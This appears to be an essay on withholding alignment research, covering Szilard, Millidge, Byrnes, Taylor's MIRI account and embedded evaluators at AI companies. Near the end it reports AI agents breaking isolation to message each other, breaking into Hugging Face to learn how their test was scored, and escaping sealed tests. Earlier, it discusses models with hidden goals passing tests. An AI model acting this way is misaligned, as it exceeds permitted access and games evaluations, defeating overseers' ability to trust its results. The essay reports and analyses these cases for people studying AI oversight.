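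If rediscovery takes two months instead of twelve, the 17-day lead lasts for two months. If AI systems also make methods improve faster, at a rate of, say, twentyfold a year, the lead itself shrinks to about six days.

But automation also makes publishing riskier. Leake pointed out that people notice only a fraction of what is public, so an obscure result may go unused for years. An AI system can read nearly everything, so a harmless-looking paper on an interpretability forum becomes more likely to reach somebody who can use it, even as withholding it becomes less useful. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the finding can be reached by search or requires an unusual idea, and nobody knows yet how good AI systems will be at coming up with such ideas.

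### Szilard and the graphite measurements

People who want to withhold alignment research sometimes point to nuclear physics, where scientists tried to withhold findings before any government required it. In early 1939, physicists had just learned that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that the neutrons this released might make a bomb possible. He feared that Germany would build one first, so in February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that they keep such results private.

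Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and his allies cabled to ask the French to withhold further results. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because some of the news was already out, and in April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released. Within days, German physicists were writing to their government about nuclear energy and explosives. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, and Szilard's American colleagues then published the papers they had delayed.

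The second attempt went better. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Graphite was cheap, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi's team at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbed few enough to work. Fermi was inclined to publish, Szilard objected, and they kept the measurement secret. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite's absorption in Germany and got a figure that was much too high, probably because of impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mostly from one plant in Norway.

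Historians disagree about whether Szilard's silence kept Germany from building the bomb. In the popular version it did, because anyone who had read the American figure would have spotted Bothe's mistake. Mark Walker has argued that German officials knew impurities might explain Bothe's result, and that they chose heavy water because graphite of the necessary purity seemed too expensive. Germany also put far less effort into its project than the United States did. On that account, publishing the measurement might have changed little.

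Keeping fission research secret also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. He took this as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

Alignment researchers are less able than Szilard was to slow others' progress by withholding a finding. The graphite result was a single, hard-to-measure number, and a wrong value could mislead a project for years. An AI company usually discovers its mistake when the next model scores badly. Szilard had to persuade a few dozen physicists, most of whom feared the same enemy, and by mid-1940 American journals were helping to hold papers back. AI researchers work for competing companies and often change employers, and the people who would have to keep quiet disagree about what the danger is.

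Szilard also wanted the Allies to have nuclear technology before Germany did, not to stop it altogether, and they used the graphite measurement to build the first reactor in 1942. A company that withholds a training method and uses it in its own models is doing something similar. Slowing AI as a whole requires much more, because everyone who knows the secret has to leave it unused.

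## What withholding does to outside scrutiny and trust

A group that withholds a finding usually also withholds the evidence that it is dangerous. Outsiders then have to trust that the finding works, that it would speed up AI, and that the group withheld it for that reason. Alignment researcher Beren Millidge argued in a 2023 essay that people in the field grant this trust too easily. He had entered the field convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, but changed his mind after seeing how people practised secrecy. The essay doesn't mention Conjecture, where he had worked.

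### Ideas that nobody criticises

Most new ideas in machine learning don't work, and their inventors usually find this out because a colleague objects or an experiment fails. Millidge thinks secrecy prevents both. A researcher who considers her idea dangerous won't show it to critics. She probably won't test it either, because the experiments are fiddly and her colleagues may frown on them as capabilities work. She may not even check whether it is new, since a literature search is tedious and she doesn't intend to pursue the idea. So she goes on believing that she has thought of something powerful and that such ideas are easy to find.

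Millidge had often heard people call an idea extremely hazardous. When they later told him what it was, he found that it had been in the literature for years, with mixed results. He adds that an apparent gap in the literature proves little, because researchers can rarely publish failures. Several doctoral students may have tried the idea and dropped it without publishing anything.

His sample may be skewed toward weak ideas, because people are more willing to reveal an idea once they have started to doubt that it is dangerous. But nobody can rebut him by citing the strong ideas without revealing them.

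Millidge also thinks secrecy rewards exaggeration. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea appears both brilliant and responsible, and no one can show that the idea is worthless. Traders who think a share is overpriced can bet against it by selling it short, which helps bring the price down, but Millidge writes that "it is impossible to short an infohazard", so people overvalue these claims. Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, which Conjecture had explicitly tried to prevent.

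Leaders can also defend a decision with reasons they say are too dangerous to share. Millidge mostly assumes good faith, but he warns that a cynical leader could use the same excuse to keep employees from comparing notes or to threaten a whistleblower. Even when leaders are honest, an employee who thinks a secret project is going wrong can't easily ask an outside expert to back her up, so whoever has more authority is more likely to win the argument.

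### Millidge's four conditions

Millidge doesn't reject secrecy altogether. He would generally keep quiet about a completely new technique that made training a hundred times faster. But he thinks people should call a finding hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence for all of the following:

- It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
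- It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
- People in machine learning don't already know about it.
- It has no implications for safety and is purely a matter of capabilities.

The last condition would rule out withholding almost any alignment research, since alignment findings have implications for safety by definition. Neither RLHF nor a complete theory of how networks learn would meet it. Taken literally, Millidge's list covers only capability ideas that alignment researchers happen to have, and doesn't help with findings that are useful for both alignment and capabilities.

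The first two conditions are also expensive to meet, because somebody has to build the system and measure the gain. A small alignment group often can't afford that, and doing it produces a tested recipe, which is more dangerous than an untested idea. Anthropic's work on induction heads would not have met these conditions in March 2022, because nobody had yet used it to design a more efficient model.

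### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, objected to using these conditions as a general rule. He would first ask what exactly a person is considering saying, to whom and in what setting. If AGI requires some new approach, somebody has probably already proposed it and been ignored. A stranger who names the right approach online does little harm, because strangers make such claims all the time. The same words might do a lot of harm in a keynote at NeurIPS, from someone who controls research funding, or alongside code that anyone can run.

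Byrnes also rejects the demand that a finding work at scale. He imagines a world with modern aeroplanes but no rockets. The first rockets would perform far worse than the planes, and for a long time wouldn't fly at all, because nobody had invented the fuel. Inventing the fuel would still be important progress. He thinks the most hazardous AI research may be happening in theoretical neuroscience, where little-known researchers build models that do nothing impressive. Each may have found one piece of how the brain works, but that piece may achieve nothing until someone has the others.

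This objection is fair, but it brings back the problem Millidge started with. If a finding can be dangerous without having a measurable effect, the researcher can't use an experiment to find out when she is wrong about the danger.

Byrnes deals with part of this by asking whether capability researchers will probably find and publish the idea themselves before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If so, it may make sense to say nothing and work on something else until they do, even if the idea has some value for alignment. He usually has other important work to do, and if the idea is wrong, he hasn't wasted time on it. He also claims no status for an idea he never mentions, and he learns whether it was any good when someone else publishes it.

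That feedback may take years to arrive, though, and he gets none on ideas that nobody else publishes. The approach also suits some people better than others. Byrnes pointed out that his own research can succeed without advanced AI systems, whereas Conjecture, as he understood it, wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some capabilities. A company with that goal can't wait for its competitors to publish.

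### Shannon and the patent clerk

Millidge thinks strict secrecy rests on a mistaken picture of science, in which one genius solves the problem and everyone else matters little. He therefore objects to the common suggestion that a few trusted insiders should review secret ideas, because they would soon have too much to read and most of the important insights would probably come from people outside the group. Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905 and could hardly have contributed if physics had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities.

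In a discussion of the essay, one commenter answered with the example of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. Before him, people generally assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of channel. Shannon showed that one can measure the capacity of any channel and the information in any message in bits, and that a message gets through almost without error if it fits the capacity. The commenter thought nobody else was close to this result. A sceptic replied that engineers had only just begun to need it in practice, because using error-correcting codes efficiently takes a digital computer, and that someone else would have worked it out before long.

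If the commenter is right about Shannon, one person can have an idea worth keeping secret. But the example doesn't show that a group of trusted insiders would work, because the group would have had to admit Shannon before anyone knew what he would discover.

### Taylor's account of MIRI

Secrecy can also damage trust among the people who keep the secret. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described this in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning and was part of the same social circle. The events took place in 2017, before MIRI publicly announced its policy.

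Taylor recalls that MIRI became very secretive that year and that she learned almost nothing about many of her colleagues' projects. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. People also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that serious discussion of the question would make it arrive sooner. This is very different from the free conversation among colleagues that Soares hoped privacy would allow.

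Taylor turned this into a general criticism in a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). She argued that MIRI made extraordinary claims to employees and donors about its own importance while withholding the information they needed to check those claims. In her words, "the information necessary to evaluate the justification for that suppression was itself suppressed." She added that MIRI constantly urged her to consider the possible harms of publishing but not those of concealment.

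Several people disputed her account. Soares, her former boss, believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but thought she had misunderstood some conversations. In the comments on her second essay, critics complained that she often presented her inferences about people's motives as facts. A MIRI employee who had not worked there at the same time as her called the essay misleading.

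One disagreement shows how secrecy can cause such misunderstandings. Taylor wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available, had refused to say more because it would be dangerous, and had encouraged her to work it out herself. She took him to mean that he knew how. Soares remembered an argument about how soon AGI would come, in which he said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in print. He denied claiming to know what they were. Taylor corrected her essay to include his version but still thought her reading had been reasonable. In an ordinary research group, she could have asked which insights he meant and concluded from a vague answer that he didn't know. But at MIRI, she would have expected a vague answer even from someone who did know.

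They also differ on where the rule against asking came from. Soares recalled that some researchers had wanted to do closed research and then couldn't agree on whether to hide the results, the direction of the work, or even who was involved. To get everyone back to work, he told them to come to him if they had trouble. Taylor remembered hearing the rule from management at a meeting and objecting to it. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered it and that MIRI might have changed it.

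Some commenters thought such a rule was normal. People who do classified work for governments often can't discuss it with the colleague at the next desk, for the same reason that Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff. Taylor replied that MIRI's rule hid only the fact that someone had a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AGI. Researchers could have told each other that they were on secret projects without saying what the projects were. Conjecture let its staff say roughly this even to strangers. It's hard to see what MIRI would have gained from the stricter rule.

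Taylor had a psychotic breakdown in October 2017 and considers the secrecy one of several causes, because she couldn't talk about what was frightening her. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander instead blamed influences outside MIRI, which Taylor disputed. It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right, but they do make Conjecture's concern for lonely staff seem sensible. A commenter who had done classified work added that employees at their company risked losing their security clearance if they admitted to money or mental health problems, so they had a strong reason to hide such problems.

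### What donors could go by

Soares had expected donors to find it harder to judge MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy still awarded MIRI a two-year grant of about $7.7 million in 2020, when the policy was already in force. Donors can look at what the organisation published earlier, read what its leaders write in public, and ask people who have worked with them. One commenter on MIRI's secrecy thought its leaders deserved a reputation for dangerous insights only to the extent that their public writing and recommendations from such people supported it.

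This works better for a foundation with good contacts than for someone who gives $500. Earlier publications also become a poorer guide as the organisation changes direction. Taylor, who had co-written some of MIRI's earlier work, thought the institute had published far fewer good papers since 2017 and doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She admitted that disillusionment might have influenced her view, and she had no more access to the private research than other outsiders.

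In 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the private project had largely failed. This counts in its favour, because it could have kept quiet and asked for more money. But donors learned of the failure only when MIRI decided to report it. If the research had been public, some donors could have asked a mathematician or an engineer about it earlier.

### Safety claims that rest on private methods

AI companies ask for more trust than MIRI did, because many people use their models. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed a test for hidden goals. How much that means depends on how often the test catches models that do have hidden goals. If the company has published its method, other researchers can build models with known hidden goals and see how many the test finds, rather than having to guess.

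Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five has a hidden goal, and that 95% of the models without one pass the test. The chance that a model has a hidden goal even though it passed depends on how good the test is:

| What outsiders know about the test | Chance that a model which passed has a hidden goal |
|---|---|
| It catches 90% of models with hidden goals | 2.6% |
| It catches 30% of them | 15.6% |
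| It could equally well be either | 9.5% |

So a company that keeps an excellent test private loses much of the benefit. Outsiders who can't tell the test from a poor one should remain nearly four times as worried as they would be if they knew how good it was.

A company can also choose which tests to report. Suppose it tries three tests that each catch 60% of models with hidden goals, and their errors are independent. A model with a hidden goal will pass at least one of them 78% of the time, and the company could then truthfully announce that its model passed a test. Outsiders also need to know whether the company trained the model on the test, since a model can learn to pass a test without losing its hidden goal.

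A company may still have good reason not to publish the testing method, since developers could train later models to pass the test. Outsiders then need another way to check the claim.

### Proving a secret without telling it

Taylor observed that people can prove they have some kinds of secret knowledge without revealing it. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians used secret methods to win public contests. The audience could check the answers without learning how the winner had found them.

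An alignment team could do much the same with a blind trial. An independent organisation would prepare 40 models, half of them with hidden goals, and the team would use its private method to identify which was which. Someone guessing would get 36 or more right less than once in ten million attempts, so a score that high would show outsiders that the method works on models of this kind. They still wouldn't know why it works or when it might fail, and goals planted deliberately may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Competitors would also learn that such a method exists, which may be the most valuable information about it.

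Scientists have also found ways to prove when they knew something. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that they spelled *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. Today a researcher would use a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file into a short string of characters. She writes up her finding in a file, adds a long random number and publishes the file's hash with a date. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the file, and the random number stops people from testing guesses. When she later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she had written exactly this text by that date.

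A dated commitment lets a researcher wait to publish without losing credit for her discovery. It also partly answers Millidge's complaint that nobody can judge a claimed secret. Once someone else publishes the idea, she can open her sealed file, and others can check whether the idea was as powerful as she said.

But a researcher could commit to 100 guesses and open only the one that came true. If each has a 2% chance of turning out to be important, the chance that at least one does is 87%. To rule this out, she would have to number her commitments publicly and promise to open all of them eventually, or let a trusted outsider read the ones that remain too dangerous to open. A commitment also doesn't help anyone criticise the idea while it is secret.

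Publishing results without methods has a similar limitation. A team might report that it had made a model more honest and give the scores, but omit the training procedure. Other people could debate whether the scores measured honesty, but they couldn't repeat the experiment or find any mistakes in it. *Science* rejected the first version of Microsoft's protein paper for a related reason.

Setting a date to reconsider each secret would take little effort. After a year, say, the team would check whether anyone else had published the finding and whether anyone had used it, and the secrecy would end unless somebody could still give a reason for it. The team should have to make a decision on that date but not necessarily publish, because the finding may still be dangerous. Over time, the team would also learn how good its judgment was. If eight of ten secrets had appeared in other people's papers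 with no visible effect on AI progress, it should probably withhold less. Conjecture's published rules didn't include a review date.

### Outsiders inside the companies

As a remedy, AI companies have begun trying to let outsiders see private material under an agreement about what they may publish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated alongside the AI safety group Redwood Research, and both reported in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

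The investigation gave the public an account that didn't depend only on OpenAI's word. However, the attack was already public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet, but with an unpublished training method, outsiders may not know there is anything to investigate. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR later investigated cases in which Anthropic's models had escaped from sealed tests and entered other organisations' systems.

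In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company, and Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. The overlap between safety and capabilities then complicated the negotiations, because the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks may be information the company regards as crucial intellectual property. Reuters reported, in an article NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that both companies had sought considerable control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

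Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the last restriction a little more narrowly, as covering certain details of the architecture. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access:

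| Level of access | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Material for one limited investigation | Anthropic has to approve | SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report |
| Intermediate | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Employee-level | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | The evaluator, though Anthropic can redact | METR |

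The rule on redactions is the most useful part of this arrangement. Anthropic can redact only information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Readers would then know that a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see, and whether METR thinks they should be able to see it, whereas MIRI's donors had nobody who could tell them this.

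The ban on architecture could still matter for safety. Suppose Anthropic relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, and then adopted a design that did more of the reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator who couldn't study the design might not realise how much weaker the check had become. But a leak about architecture would probably help competitors more than any other leak, so one can defend the restriction on safety grounds as well as commercial ones.

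METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices. Nobody has announced that it will also judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold particular research, but it would be well placed to do so. It could report how many alignment papers Anthropic's internal review had stopped and how often the stated reason was safety, without describing any of the findings. This would show whether the company's explanation of its secrecy was accurate, though alignment researchers elsewhere would still lack the findings.

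Six people may be too few for this work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff. Bank inspectors also have legal authority, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and take part voluntarily.

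Some of those evaluators have other reasons to please the company. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one in this role should have other significant business with the company under review. If Accenture found that Anthropic was withholding a safety method for commercial reasons, it would have to criticise a business partner to report it.

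OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive company information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

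Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is presumably the same sensitive information. Balesni says that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their phones for messages to outsiders. If so, evaluators will have trouble there even with good formal access. METR had asked AI companies to allow private interviews with staff. It needs these interviews because even an evaluator who can open every file has to know which ones to look for.
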